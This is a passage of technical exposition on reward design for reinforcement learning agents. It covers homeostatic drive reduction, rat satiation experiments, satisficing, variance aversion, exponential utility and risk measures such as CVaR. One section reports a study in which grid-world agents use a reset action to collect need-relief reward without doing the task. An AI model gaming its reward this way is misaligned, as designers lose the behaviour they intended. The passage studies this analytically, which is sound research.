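The explanation depends on rewarding changes in drive. Suppose the agent instead receives a reward of $-D$ at every step. With discounting, this reward ranks all policies the same way, since the two returns differ only by a constant and a positive factor. But it also works without discounting, because an agent that minimises its average drive has good reason not to starve. The argument therefore shows that an agent rewarded for reducing its drive has to discount, but not that staying healthy requires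 discounting.

### What satiation refutes

An agent of this kind maximises expected discounted reward and still stops eating. Its reward is Markov because the body's food level is part of the state. The proof that no Markov reward can express a cap on meals does not apply, since a meal at level 2 and a meal at level 10 are now different transitions.

Satiation therefore refutes the assumption that a gram of food always brings the same reward, but it is compatible with maximising expected discounted reward if the state includes the agent's bodily state.

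This defence yields predictions only if the researcher establishes the bodily level before the animal chooses. Keramati and Gutkin try to do this by defining reward through physiological stability, which researchers can observe without relying on the animal's choices. This works for water, salt or temperature, but they concede that it doesn't yet work for companionship or novelty, which have no known regulatory system.

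Overeating is harder to predict in this way. To account for it, Keramati and Gutkin add a bonus $T$ to the reward of very tasty food. When the distance from the set point is squared, a bonus of $T$ on a portion of size $K$ has the same effect as raising the set point by $T/2K$. With $T = 16$ and portions of four units, the agent behaves as if its set point were 12 instead of 10. In their simulations, agents with access to such food do settle above the set point. But unless someone measures $T$ separately, it can be chosen to fit any amount of overeating.

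### Rats that have eaten enough of one food

Psychologists study satiation through outcome devaluation, in which they lower the value of a food and then measure how hard an animal works for it. *Outcome devaluation by specific satiety disrupts sensory-specific Pavlovian-to-instrumental transfer* reports a typical experiment with 16 rats and two levers, one for sucrose and one for maltodextrin, a starchy carbohydrate. After training, each rat had an hour's free access to one of the two foods. It could then press either lever for nine minutes, but neither delivered food. The rats pressed less for the food they had just eaten. If satiety had no effect, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand such experiments (F = 31.6).

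Withholding the food is important because, if the levers still delivered it, a rat could learn press by press that it now valued sucrose less. Without deliveries, the rat has to rely on its memory of which food each lever used to deliver and on how much it values that food now. A learner that had stored only a fixed number for each lever would not change its preference.

The effect is robust. *A thalamocortical circuit for updating action-outcome associations* reports it in 14 rats with brain lesions. One group ate an average of 9.9 grams during the hour of free access and the other only 5.5, but both then clearly preferred the lever for the food they had not just eaten. In *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure*, 30 rats showed the effect regardless of which of three treatments they had received. *A time course analysis of satiety-induced instrumental outcome devaluation*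 found it still present two hours after the meal.

General fullness can't explain why rats turn from one lever to the other. They lose their appetite for the particular food they have eaten, an effect called sensory-specific satiety. *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism* controlled for general fullness using a single lever. On one day each mouse ate its fill of the pellets it had worked for, and on another day it ate its fill of ordinary grain. The mice were full on both days, so any difference in pressing must come from the value of the pellets. Sensory-specific satiety occurs in mice, rats and primates, according to a commentary on *Cafeteria diet impairs expression of sensory-specific satiety and stimulus-outcome learning*. The commentary also notes that animals gain weight faster on a varied diet than on a single food.

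These findings are hard to explain with a model that has a single energy level, because an hour of eating sucrose would then reduce the appetite for maltodextrin too. Keramati and Gutkin's model allows more levels, but "sucrose eaten in the last hour" is not really a bodily need. It could still be included in the state, so the findings are compatible with expected discounted reward. They are harder to reconcile with the idea that reward depends only on how far the body is from a healthy state.

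### Learning what a food is worth when hungry

A change in hunger or thirst does not automatically change how hard a rat works. Lopez and Paredes-Olay (1999), in *Sensitivity of instrumental responses to an upshift in water deprivation*, trained rats to press a lever for a sweet solution while they had free access to water. Half had tasted the solution only after 22.5 hours without water, and the other half only when they weren't thirsty. The experimenters then made half of each group thirsty, which gave four groups of seven, and let all the rats press a lever that delivered nothing.

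Thirst increased lever pressing only in the rats that had tasted the solution while thirsty. Thirsty rats without that experience did not press significantly more than rats that had water. Once the lever delivered the solution again, both thirsty groups pressed more than the others, so both found the solution rewarding.

This is modest evidence, since each group had only seven rats and the F ratio for the crucial interaction was only 4.58. But in a second experiment with two levers, thirsty rats also favoured the lever for whichever solution they had previously drunk while thirsty. Lopez and Paredes-Olay also describe a 1992 study in which Bernard Balleine found the same pattern for hunger, in both directions. Rats that had learned to press for pellets while hungry pressed less when full only if they had already eaten the pellets on a full stomach. *Motivational control after extended instrumental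 training* replicated this finding and showed that the effect of that experience depended on the amount of training.

Neither of the obvious reinforcement learning models predicts these results. A planner that knows what the solution does for its body and senses its own thirst should press more as soon as it becomes thirsty, without first tasting the solution in that state. A learner that stores a value for each action in each bodily state should not press more even after tasting the solution in another cage, because it has never pressed the lever while thirsty. Yet the rats that had tasted it did press more. The rats seem to learn what a particular food is worth in a particular state and combine this with their knowledge of which action produces it.

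Animals can sometimes revalue a good without such experience. *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* contrasts this research with an experiment by Robinson and Berridge, in which rats that lacked salt revalued it immediately. The need for salt may be a special case, or the two experiments may measure different brain systems.

A rat also has to remember a food's lowered value. Balleine and Dickinson (2000), in *The Effect of Lesions of the Insular Cortex on Instrumental Conditioning*, damaged a brain region involved in taste. The lesion weakened the effect of satiety on pressing, but only in tests without the food.

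Habit further limits the influence of satiety. *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* describes 13 rats for which the appearance of the lever signalled each trial. After one training session, the rats pressed the lever less when they were full of the food it delivered. With further sessions, their pressing rapidly became insensitive to this drop in the food's value. The model fails to predict the behaviour of a habitual rat, which works for food it has had enough of. This failure is weak evidence about whether the rat's goal fits the model, because the behaviour may lag behind the goal.

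### Data that homeostatic models reproduce

Keramati and Gutkin's main test comes from a 1969 experiment by David McFarland. Thirsty animals first learned to peck a green key for water. The green key then stopped working, and a yellow key delivered water instead, either into the mouth or directly into the stomach through a tube. The animals that could drink switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as their thirst faded. The others never began pecking it regularly, even though the same amount of water reached their stomachs. When the experimenter divided the water between mouth and stomach, the total amount alone determined when the animals were sated.

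To reproduce this, the model separates the estimated effect of a drink from its real effect. The animal calculates its reward from what it tastes, while its water level changes by the amount that reaches its body. The simulated response then rises through learning and falls through satiation. Ordinary reinforcement learning explains only the rise, and classical models of homeostasis only the fall. The simulation shows that one mechanism can produce both, but Keramati and Gutkin built the difference between mouth and stomach into the model as an assumption. A stronger test would be to check the model's prediction that animals reach satiety faster when a larger share of the water passes through the mouth.

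The model also explains why an animal may deliberately move away from its set point. In a 1980 experiment, rats received a signal before each daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the fall in temperature gradually disappeared. When the signal came without alcohol on the ninth day, the rats' temperature rose above normal, so they had learned to warm up in advance. Hull's theory could not easily explain this, because warming a body that is already at the right temperature increases drive. For an agent that maximises discounted return, the early deviation is worthwhile because it prevents a larger one later.

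A newer study, *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023), compares the model with brain activity as well as behaviour. It simulated rats short of sodium. In the original ten-minute test, real rats could drink from two bottles, and when one contained sodium and the other potassium, they took only about a tenth of their drink from the potassium solution. Duriez and colleagues adjusted the set point, learning rate and other parameters until the simulated rats did the same.

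They then compared the simulated rats' prediction errors, the differences between received and expected reward, with recordings of dopamine, a brain chemical that many neuroscientists believe carries this signal. In both, the response to sodium grew with deprivation and shrank with satiety. This is better evidence for the model than the match with the bottle test, because the parameters were chosen to fit drinking, not dopamine. The simulated rats also drank sodium and lithium equally, as real rats do, but this is weak evidence because the model assumes that the two salts taste the same to a rat that has not yet felt their effects.

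### Artificial agents with satiating rewards

Designers have begun to build agents that aim for enough instead of the maximum. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the drive-based reward to simulated agents that have to feed themselves. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* describes an agent that plays the video game Pong. The designer specifies a final score at the start, and the same trained agent can reach various scores within a range. Here the designer wants satiation, and a learning system can evidently acquire it.

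Some researchers hope that such goals are also safer, because an agent that can have enough has less reason to take extreme measures. With drive reduction, the formula for the return implies that no behaviour can earn more than the initial drive, because drives are never negative.

*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) tests whether this limit keeps agents from exploiting a reward. The agents had to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in a small grid world within 640 steps. They were rewarded for reaching the goal and also for relieving three needs: to see new views, to pick up objects and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew at every step. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 0.75, and agents could never earn more than 0.75 from relief in one episode.

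Some agents also had an action that reset all three needs to zero. Using it is a form of tampering, because the agent gets the reward for relief without doing anything meant to bring it. Agents learned the task in 2 of 80 training runs with the reset available and in 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, they succeeded in 0 of 20 runs with the reset and 20 of 20 without it.

The agents failed even though they could have earned more reward by solving the task. An agent that never reaches the goal can earn at most 0.75. Metoyer calculated that an agent that resets its needs once or twice and then solves the task earns at least 1.46 on each of 200 sampled layouts. The trained agents earned only about 0.7.

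"Tampering" also implies more purpose than the agents' behaviour had. Most of their actions were close to random. When needs grew slowly, they used the reset in 6 to 10% of steps, less than the 14% expected from choosing randomly among seven actions. When needs grew faster, they used it in 19 to 27%. Metoyer suggests that an agent pressing the reset at random already collects nearly all the available relief, and that this frequent reward obscures the rare reward for reaching the goal. The experiments did not test this explanation.

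A penalty of 0.1 per reset was enough for agents to succeed at the task again in all 20 runs, while a penalty of 0.01 led to only 3 successes. Satiation itself did not cause the failures. In one comparison, agents succeeded in 11 of 20 runs with only the task reward, in all 20 with the satiating reward, and in 1 with both the satiating reward and a penalty-free reset.

The study shows that limiting the reward from an exploit doesn't guarantee that a learner will find something better. It does not show that satiating rewards are more vulnerable than others, because Metoyer gave no other kind of internal reward a reset. In a related test without the reset, agents with an unlimited bonus for picking up objects picked them up about 297 times per episode in all 20 runs. The study also used only one learning algorithm, in essentially one configuration, on two small tasks. Metoyer did not vary the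 setting that encourages random behaviour, which could matter a great deal for agents that ended up acting almost at random.

### Satisficing as a way of choosing

Satisficing can describe what an agent wants or how it searches. If the agent gains nothing from exceeding its aspiration level, satisficing is the threshold case described above. But someone who takes the first decent flat may well have preferred a better one. The aspiration level is then part of a choice rule, and the agent's goal may still be to get as much as possible.

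Researchers study such rules in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. For example, Michel and Ortner's SAT-UCB rule chooses among the options whose observed average meets the level, and explores like a conventional maximiser when none does. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (Shinriki, Kono and Takahashi, 2026) analyses a rule that scores each option by multiplying its share of past trials by its observed average minus the level.

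Suppose that option A has averaged 0.6 over 80 trials and option B 0.7 over 20. With an aspiration level of 0.5, A scores $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ and B scores $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so the agent stays with the familiar A even though B has the higher average. With a level of 0.8, both averages fall below the aspiration level. A then scores −0.16 and B −0.02, so the agent tries B. The rule makes the agent favour familiar options when their averages exceed its aspiration level and explore when they fall short.

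The aspiration level also determines whether satisficing differs from maximising. If it lies between the true averages of the best and second-best options, only the best option is good enough. If it is lower, the agent may settle for an inferior option. If it is higher than any option can reach, this agent never stops exploring. In simulations by Shinriki and colleagues, agents lost less reward when they adjusted an unattainable level based on experience.

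A common objection is that satisficing is just maximisation with search costs included. Suppose a flat hunter values flats at anything from 0 to 100, all equally likely, and pays $c$ for each viewing. After seeing a flat worth $a$, the hunter can expect one more viewing to bring an improvement of $(100-a)^2/200$, and should stop when this no longer exceeds $c$. If $c$ is 2, the best rule is to take the first flat worth at least 80. If $c$ is 8, the threshold falls to 60. A maximiser therefore behaves exactly like a satisficer with an aspiration level. Reinforcement learning can represent this with a negative reward for each viewing, so stopping at "good enough" does not by itself contradict expected discounted reward.

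A maximiser and a satisficer behave differently when circumstances change. If viewings become free, the maximiser keeps looking for something closer to 100, while a satisficer with a fixed level of 80 still takes the first flat that reaches it. The maximiser also becomes choosier as soon as it learns that better flats have come onto the market. If the satisficer's level also adjusts with experience, the difference is harder to observe.

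Even where both accounts predict the same choices, the maximiser needs to know more than the satisficer, because it has to calculate where to stop from the range of flats and the cost of a viewing. Learning these things and doing the calculation also take effort. The maximiser could include that effort in its calculation, but finding the best rule would then be even harder. Simon proposed satisficing for agents with limited resources, who can use an aspiration level to act without solving that problem.

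## Aversion to variance

An agent can want every further unit of reward and still prefer a safe option to a gamble with a higher mean. We can model this by applying a concave utility function to the return $G$ and maximising $\mathbb{E}[U(G)]$, or by penalising variance and maximising $\mathbb{E}[G] - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on variance. The two models often select the same option in a single choice, but they represent different kinds of preference.

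A concave utility function values each possible return independently of the others, whereas under a variance penalty an outcome's contribution depends on what else might have happened. A return of 11 incurs no penalty when it is certain, but a large one when the alternative is 0.

Variance can also harm someone who does not dislike it in itself. *Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) describes a plant population that grows by 30% in a good year and shrinks by 25% in a bad one. If the two are equally likely, the mean population grows by 2.5% a year. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by $1.3 \times 0.75 = 0.975$, so it almost certainly dies out in the end. Someone who wants the plants to survive therefore has reason to prefer steadier growth.

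### The variance penalty

Harry Markowitz proposed weighing mean against variance in 1952, as a way of choosing a financial portfolio. The method needs only two statistics and one weight. For the gamble of 11 or 0, the mean is 5.5 and the variance 30.25, so the agent prefers the sure 5 when

$$5.5 - 30.25\,\lambda < 5, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \lambda > \frac{0.5}{30.25} \approx 0.017$$

Penalising variance can lower a gamble's score when its good outcome improves. An even chance of 0 or $x$ has a mean of $x/2$ and a variance of $x^2/4$, so its score is $x/2 - \lambda x^2/4$. The score rises until $x = 1/\lambda$, then falls, and is negative beyond $x = 2/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent prefers an even chance of 20 to an even chance of 30, and prefers nothing to an even chance of 50.

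If $\lambda$ is above 2, this happens even at $x = 1$. A coin flip between 0 and 1 then scores $0.5 - 0.25\lambda$, which is below zero, so the agent prefers a sure 0. This violates dominance, the principle that one should not reject an option that is never worse than the alternative and sometimes better.

The agent in the same example also violates independence. It prefers a sure 1 to a sure 0. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the agent gets what it chose or gets 0. Choosing the 1 then gives an even chance of 1 or 0, while choosing the 0 still gives a sure 0. If $\lambda$ is above 2, the agent switches to the 0, although independence requires it to keep choosing the 1.

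A designer can avoid the violations of dominance by choosing a small enough weight. If all possible returns lie within a range of width $R$, a weight of at most $1/(2R)$ is sufficient. For returns between 0 and 11 this allows weights up to about 0.045, some of which still make the agent refuse the gamble. But the designer has to know the range in advance.

Independence fails for every positive weight. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the gamble is exactly as good as a sure 3.99, so independence requires a coin flip between the two to be just as good as either. But the flip scores only 3.96, because the two options have different means and mixing them adds variance that neither had alone.

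Quadratic utility comes close to the variance penalty without this defect. If $U(G) = G - \alpha G^2$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[U(G)] = \mathbb{E}[G] - \alpha\,\big(\mathrm{Var}[G] + \mathbb{E}[G]^2\big)$$

This agent also considers only the mean and variance, and it refuses the gamble once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.014. It satisfies independence because it assigns each return a fixed value and averages those values. But the value falls as the return rises above $1/(2\alpha)$, so Skalse and Abate note that economists usually restrict the function to returns below that point.

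### How earlier rewards affect the next choice

Bowling and colleagues use a two-step example to show that a variance-averse agent may need to remember its past rewards. The agent first gets a reward of 0 or 1 by chance, here with equal probability. It then chooses between an action that gives 0 and one that gives 1.

| Second reward the agent chooses | Possible returns | Mean | Variance | Score |
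|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1 or 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | $1.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| Always 0 | 0 or 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | $0.5 - 0.25\lambda$ |
| The same as the first | 0 or 2 | 1 | 1 | $1 - \lambda$ |
| The opposite of the first | always 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Once $\lambda$ exceeds 2, the best plan is to choose the opposite of the first reward. A policy can't do this if the state doesn't record that reward.

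The threshold is 2 because the agent's choice is the coin flip between 0 and 1 again, with 1 added to every outcome. After a first reward of 1, the agent throws away a second reward just to make its return predictable. One might therefore suspect that only an agent with absurd preferences needs the memory.

A gentler example shows otherwise. Let the first reward be 0 or 10 with equal probability, and let the second choice be between a sure 5 and the gamble of 11 or 0. With $\lambda = 0.018$, the four possible plans score as follows:

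| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Gamble only after a 0 | 9.57 |
| Never gamble | 9.55 |
| Always gamble | 9.51 |
| Gamble only after a 10 | 9.48 |

Without earlier rewards, this agent would refuse the gamble, since its weight of 0.018 is just above the threshold of 0.017. After a poor start it accepts, because the gamble's higher mean brings the expected total closer to what the agent would have had after a good start. The weight is too small to cause violations of dominance, so the dependence on past rewards comes from the penalty itself.

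This dependence makes good policies hard to find, although evaluating a given policy is easy. Researchers have known since the 1980s how to compute the variance of a given policy's return step by step (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023). But *Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (2011) proves that maximising the mean return under a limit on its variance is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case quickly. In 2025, *Mean-Variance Optimization and Algorithm for Finite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* still described the lack of an efficient method for accumulated rewards as a gap in the field.

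### Exponential utility

Exponential utility keeps much of the variance penalty's simplicity and avoids its worst defects. Its formula is

$$U(G) = 1 - e^{-aG}$$

where a larger $a > 0$ means more risk aversion. The function always increases, so a better outcome never makes an option worse. The certainty equivalent follows from solving $U(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(G)]$ for $c$:

$$c = -\frac{1}{a}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-aG}\big]$$

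This is the entropic risk measure. As $a$ approaches 0, the measure approaches the mean return, and as $a$ grows, it approaches the lowest possible return. If $a$ is negative, the formula describes an agent that seeks risk.

For small $a$, the entropic risk measure is close to a variance penalty. Replacing $e^{-aG}$ by $1 - aG + \tfrac{1}{2}a^2G^2$ and the logarithm of $1+z$ by $z - \tfrac{1}{2}z^2$, and dropping higher powers of $a$, gives

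$$c \approx \mathbb{E}[G] - \frac{a}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[G]$$

This formula is exact if the return has a normal distribution. The weight on variance is $a/2$, so under the approximation the agent is indifferent between the sure 5 and the gamble at $a = 2 \times 0.0165 \approx 0.033$. The exact condition, $1 - e^{-5a} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - e^{-11a})$, also gives $a \approx 0.033$.

The approximation breaks down when $a$ is large relative to the stakes. At $a = 1$ it gives the gamble a value of −9.6, although the agent can't lose anything and the exact certainty equivalent is 0.69. The table below compares the two criteria for an even chance of 0 or a prize, with $\lambda = 0.05$ and the matching $a = 0.1$.

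| Prize | Mean | Mean minus 0.05 × variance | Entropic risk measure, $a = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 5.5 | 3.99 | 4.06 |
| 20 | 10 | 5 | 5.66 |
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 6.75 |
| 100 | 50 | −75 | 6.93 |

In the last column, the value rises with the prize but never exceeds $\ln 2 / 0.1 \approx 6.93$. The agent would therefore take a sure 7 over an even chance of any prize, however large.

An agent with exponential utility also doesn't need to remember past rewards, at least when the return is an undiscounted sum. If the agent has already received $x$ and can still receive $y$, then $e^{-a(x+y)} = e^{-ax}e^{-ay}$. The past reward multiplies the value of every remaining option by the same positive number, so it can't change which option is best. In the example with a first reward of 0 or 10, the agent makes the same second choice in both cases. This property also makes planning much easier, as a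 later section explains.

The property is less attractive as a description of people, because a millionaire and a pauper with the same $a$ would accept exactly the same gambles. It also causes trouble when an agent faces many gambles. At $a = 0.05$, one gamble of 11 or 0 is worth 4.75 to the agent. The certainty equivalents of independent gambles add up, so a thousand of them are worth about 4,750. The agent would therefore rather have a sure 5,000, even though the gambles together would almost certainly bring more, as in the earlier example of the firm with a thousand machines. A variance penalty has the same effect, because the variances of independent gambles also add up. A designer therefore has to choose $a$ or $\lambda$ for the scale of the whole return, since a value that seems sensible for one gamble may be far too cautious for a thousand.

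### Can another reward function produce the same risk aversion?

A designer might try to make an agent risk-averse by changing its rewards instead of its algorithm. Given rewards $R_1$ with return $G_1$, the designer would need new rewards $R_2$ whose return is $G_2 = f(G_1)$ for some concave, increasing $f$. An ordinary agent that maximised $\mathbb{E}[G_2]$ would then be risk-averse about $G_1$.

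Skalse and Abate prove that this is impossible in general. If two Markov reward functions with the same fixed discount factor $\gamma \geq 0.5$ rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, then their returns satisfy $G_1 = b\,G_2 + a_0$ for some constants $a_0$ and $b > 0$. This positive affine transformation preserves the ranking of gambles, so the new agent is no more risk-averse than the old one. The theorem rules out exponential, quadratic, logarithmic and power functions of the return, including the square root.

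A simplified version of the proof needs only three transitions, with rewards of 0, 5 and 11. The agent can get the same return by repeating the middle transition forever or by taking the other two in a suitable order, so that the 11s carry 5/11 of the total discounted weight. If $R_2$ ranks all courses of events in the same order as $R_1$, it must also give these two equal returns. Its reward for the middle transition must therefore lie 5/11 of the way from its reward for the first to its reward for the third, just as 5 lies 5/11 of the way from 0 to 11. The same argument applies to every transition, so a designer can change only the zero and the unit of the rewards.

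The proof needs $\gamma \geq 0.5$ because a lower discount factor makes some divisions of the weight impossible. At $\gamma = 0.4$, the first step carries 60% of the total weight, so no sequence can give the 11s a share of 5/11. Skalse and Abate leave open whether the theorem itself needs this condition, but it does need some lower limit. At $\gamma = 0.1$, rewards of 0, 5 and 11 rank all courses of events in the same order as rewards of 0, 6 and 11, because the first difference between two courses always outweighs everything after it. Yet one set of rewards is not an affine transformation of the other. The condition hardly matters in practice, because designers usually set $\gamma$ to at least 0.9.

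A more important assumption is that any transition can follow any other. It fails in a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to a state until the episode is over, so the designer can assign any utility to each final outcome. Skalse and Abate object that this requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and that the resulting rewards would not produce the same behaviour in other environments.

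#### A variable discount factor makes it possible

The theorem seems to conflict with a simple identity. Let $G$ be an undiscounted sum that consists of a first reward $r$ and the rest, $G'$. Then

$$1 - e^{-a(r + G')} = \big(1 - e^{-ar}\big) + e^{-ar}\,\big(1 - e^{-aG'}\big)$$

The left side is the utility of the whole return. The right side is a new reward, $r' = 1 - e^{-ar}$, plus the utility of the remaining return multiplied by $e^{-ar}$. Maximising expected exponential utility is therefore the same as maximising expected return with reward $r'$ and a discount factor of $e^{-ar}$ for that transition.

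For example, let $a = 0.1$ and let the agent receive 5 and then 6. The new rewards are 0.393 and 0.451, and the first transition has a discount factor of 0.607. The new return is $0.393 + 0.607 \times 0.451 \approx 0.667$, which equals $1 - e^{-1.1}$.

The identity is consistent with the theorem because it breaks two of the theorem's assumptions. The original rewards are undiscounted, and the new discount factor depends on the reward. Each reward reduces the weight of all later rewards, which a fixed $\gamma$ can't do. The meals in an earlier section, each worth half as much as the one before, are an example of exponential utility with $a = \ln 2$, apart from the choice of unit.

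*The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) uses the same property of exponential utility to assign each transition a reward and a multiplier. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derive the same form from memorylessness, the axiom that the past does not change the ranking of futures. If every reward is zero or positive, the multipliers lie between 0 and 1, and the preferences satisfy all five axioms of Bowling and colleagues. So exponential risk aversion about an undiscounted total is compatible with a Markov reward if the discount factor can vary.

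Negative rewards make the multiplier greater than 1, which the Markov reward theorem does not allow. Baier and colleagues show that the expected value of $e^{-aG}$ can then be infinite. Suppose an agent with $a = 1$ loses about 1.1 in reward at each step and has an even chance of escaping after each loss. Its expected total loss is only about 2.2. But each loss triples $e^{-aG}$, while the chance of another is one half, so the expected value of $e^{-aG}$ is $\tfrac{3}{2} + \tfrac{9}{4} + \tfrac{27}{8} + \cdots$, which is infinite. The agent would accept any certain loss to avoid the situation, and it could not distinguish between two policies that both risk it.

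If the original return is discounted, the identity no longer yields a reward and a multiplier of this kind. The remaining return enters as $\gamma G'$, and $1 - e^{-a\gamma G'}$ is the utility of $G'$ for an agent with the smaller risk parameter $a\gamma$. As a result, the best policy may depend on the time as well as the state, as *Finite-Time Analysis of Discounted Exponential-Utility Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and an initial $a$ of 0.05, an agent offered the choice between the sure 5 and the gamble only once would refuse the gamble at any of the first four steps and accept it at any later step.

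### Rabin's calibration argument

People often refuse small gambles with a positive mean, and economists have traditionally explained this by a concave utility of wealth. In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin showed that this explanation has absurd consequences. If someone maximises the expected value of a concave utility of wealth and would refuse an even chance of losing 10 dollars or gaining 11, whatever their wealth, they must also refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining any amount at all.

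The argument can be reconstructed by dividing wealth into blocks of 11 dollars. Take the utility of the person's last 10 dollars as the unit. Since they refuse the gamble, the next 11 dollars add at most 1 unit. They would also refuse it if they were 11 dollars richer, so the block after that adds no more than the 10 dollars just below it. Because utility is concave, those 10 dollars account for at most 10/11 of their own block. Each block therefore adds at most 10/11 as much as the one before, and even unlimited wealth adds no more than

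$$1 + \tfrac{10}{11} + \left(\tfrac{10}{11}\right)^2 + \dots = 11 \text{ units}$$

Successive losses, by contrast, lower utility by growing amounts. Losing the first 11 dollars lowers it by at least 1.1 units, and each further block of 11 dollars lowers it by at least 1.1 times as much as the block before. Losing nine blocks, or 99 dollars, therefore lowers utility by at least 14.9 units, which is more than any gain can make up for.

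The argument does not require a person to refuse the small gamble at every level of wealth, which nobody can be sure of, since a millionaire might well accept it. If the person would refuse it at every level from 100 dollars poorer to 1,100 dollars richer than they are now, the same calculation implies that they would refuse an even chance of losing 100 dollars or gaining 500,000. Few people's attitude to a ten-dollar bet changes much over that range.

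This reply doesn't work for exponential utility, because the agent's attitude to risk is the same at every level of wealth. If $a$ is about 0.0091, just large enough for the agent to refuse the small gamble, the agent also refuses any even chance of losing more than about 76 dollars, whatever the possible gain. The variance penalty does even worse, since a weight of 0.0045 is enough for the agent to refuse the small gamble, and it then refuses every even chance of losing more than about 55 dollars. This suggests that giving up expected utility does not by itself solve the problem. *Calibration Results for Non-Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply quite generally to alternatives to expected utility.

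Cox and Sadiraj defend expected utility against Rabin's argument, which they say is a problem for a utility of total wealth but not for a utility of income, as Schechter (2006) summarises in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory*. If people evaluate each gain or loss separately, their refusal of a small gamble is weak evidence of how they would value an extra dollar after winning a fortune. The derivation above depends on adding the blocks to one total, so it does not apply to a utility of income. However, the same final wealth can then have different utilities depending on the person's starting wealth. Whether this still counts as expected utility theory is partly a matter of definition, but it departs substantially from the usual economic model. A later section examines how well such models fit people's choices.

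In reinforcement learning, the return corresponds to wealth, and the reply amounts to applying a concave function to the amount received at each step instead of to the whole return. An agent that maximises the expected sum of $\sqrt{x_t}$, where $x_t$ is the money it receives at step $t$, is cautious about each payment. Its reward is also Markov, so it avoids the difficulties with variance penalties and variable discounting. But this agent refuses the gamble of 11 or 0 every time, even if it knows it will face the same choice a thousand times and can keep all its winnings.

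## Preference for a better worst case

A variance penalty counts good surprises against an option as well as bad ones. People who fear ruin or hunger rarely object to good surprises, so a rule based mainly on the worst outcomes describes them better.

### Maximin, quantiles, CVaR and risk-weighted utility

The worst-case agent from the first section follows maximin, the simplest such rule, which selects the option whose worst possible outcome is best. The agent needs to know which outcomes are possible, but not how probable they are.

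An agent that uses value at risk does consider probabilities. It ignores the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes and scores an option by the lowest outcome that remains, which is a quantile of the distribution. If $\alpha$ is below one half, the gamble scores 0 and the agent takes the sure 5. If $\alpha$ is one half or more, the gamble scores 11 and the agent accepts it. The score does not depend on how bad the ignored outcomes are, so with $\alpha = 0.05$ the agent turns down a sure 5 for a 96% chance of 6 and a 4% chance of losing a million.

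Conditional value at risk (CVaR) avoids this problem, because it is the mean of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023), in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, define it for rewards as

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \max_z \Big( z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(z - X)^+\big] \Big)$$

where $(z-X)^+$ is the amount by which $X$ falls short of $z$, or 0 if it doesn't. The maximum occurs where $z$ separates the worst fraction $\alpha$ from the rest. For the gamble with $\alpha$ above one half, that point is 11 and the average shortfall is 5.5, so the CVaR is $11 - 5.5/\alpha$. The agent therefore takes the sure 5 for every $\alpha$ below 11/12, or about 0.917. At $\alpha = 1$ the CVaR is the mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 it approaches the lowest possible outcome.

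In all three rules, the weight of an outcome depends on its rank among the possible outcomes. The economist John Quiggin proposed a general theory of this kind in 1982, and the philosopher Lara Buchak developed it into risk-weighted expected utility. For an option with two outcomes, Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, starts from the utility of the worse outcome $x_1$ and adds part of the improvement that the better outcome $x_2$ would bring:

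$$u(x_1) + r(p)\,[\,u(x_2) - u(x_1)\,]$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the better outcome. The risk function $r$ never decreases, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility. If $r$ is convex, so that it rises slowly at first and then steeply, the agent gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

With more outcomes, the agent adds the improvements one at a time. Buchak's example is a gamble that pays 1 dollar with probability ½ and 2 or 4 dollars with probability ¼ each. The agent is sure of 1 dollar, has a ½ chance of at least 1 more, and a ¼ chance of another 2. If $r(p) = p^2$ and utility is simply money, the gamble is worth $1 + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{16} \times 2 = 1.375$ dollars, while its mean is 2. With this risk function, the agent values a gamble at the average of the worse of two independent draws from it.

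The table shows each rule applied to the gamble of 11 or 0 when utility equals return. Each rule corresponds to a risk function $r$, so the gamble is worth 11 times $r(½)$, and the agent takes the sure 5 when $r(½)$ is below 5/11.

| Rule | $r(½)$ | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.5 | 5.5 | gamble |
| Maximin | 0 | 0 | sure 5 |
| Value at risk, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0 | 0 | sure 5 |
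| Value at risk, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 1 | 11 | gamble |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 0 | 0 | sure 5 |
| CVaR, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 0.444 | 4.89 | sure 5 |
| Risk-weighted, $r(p) = p^2$ | 0.25 | 2.75 | sure 5 |

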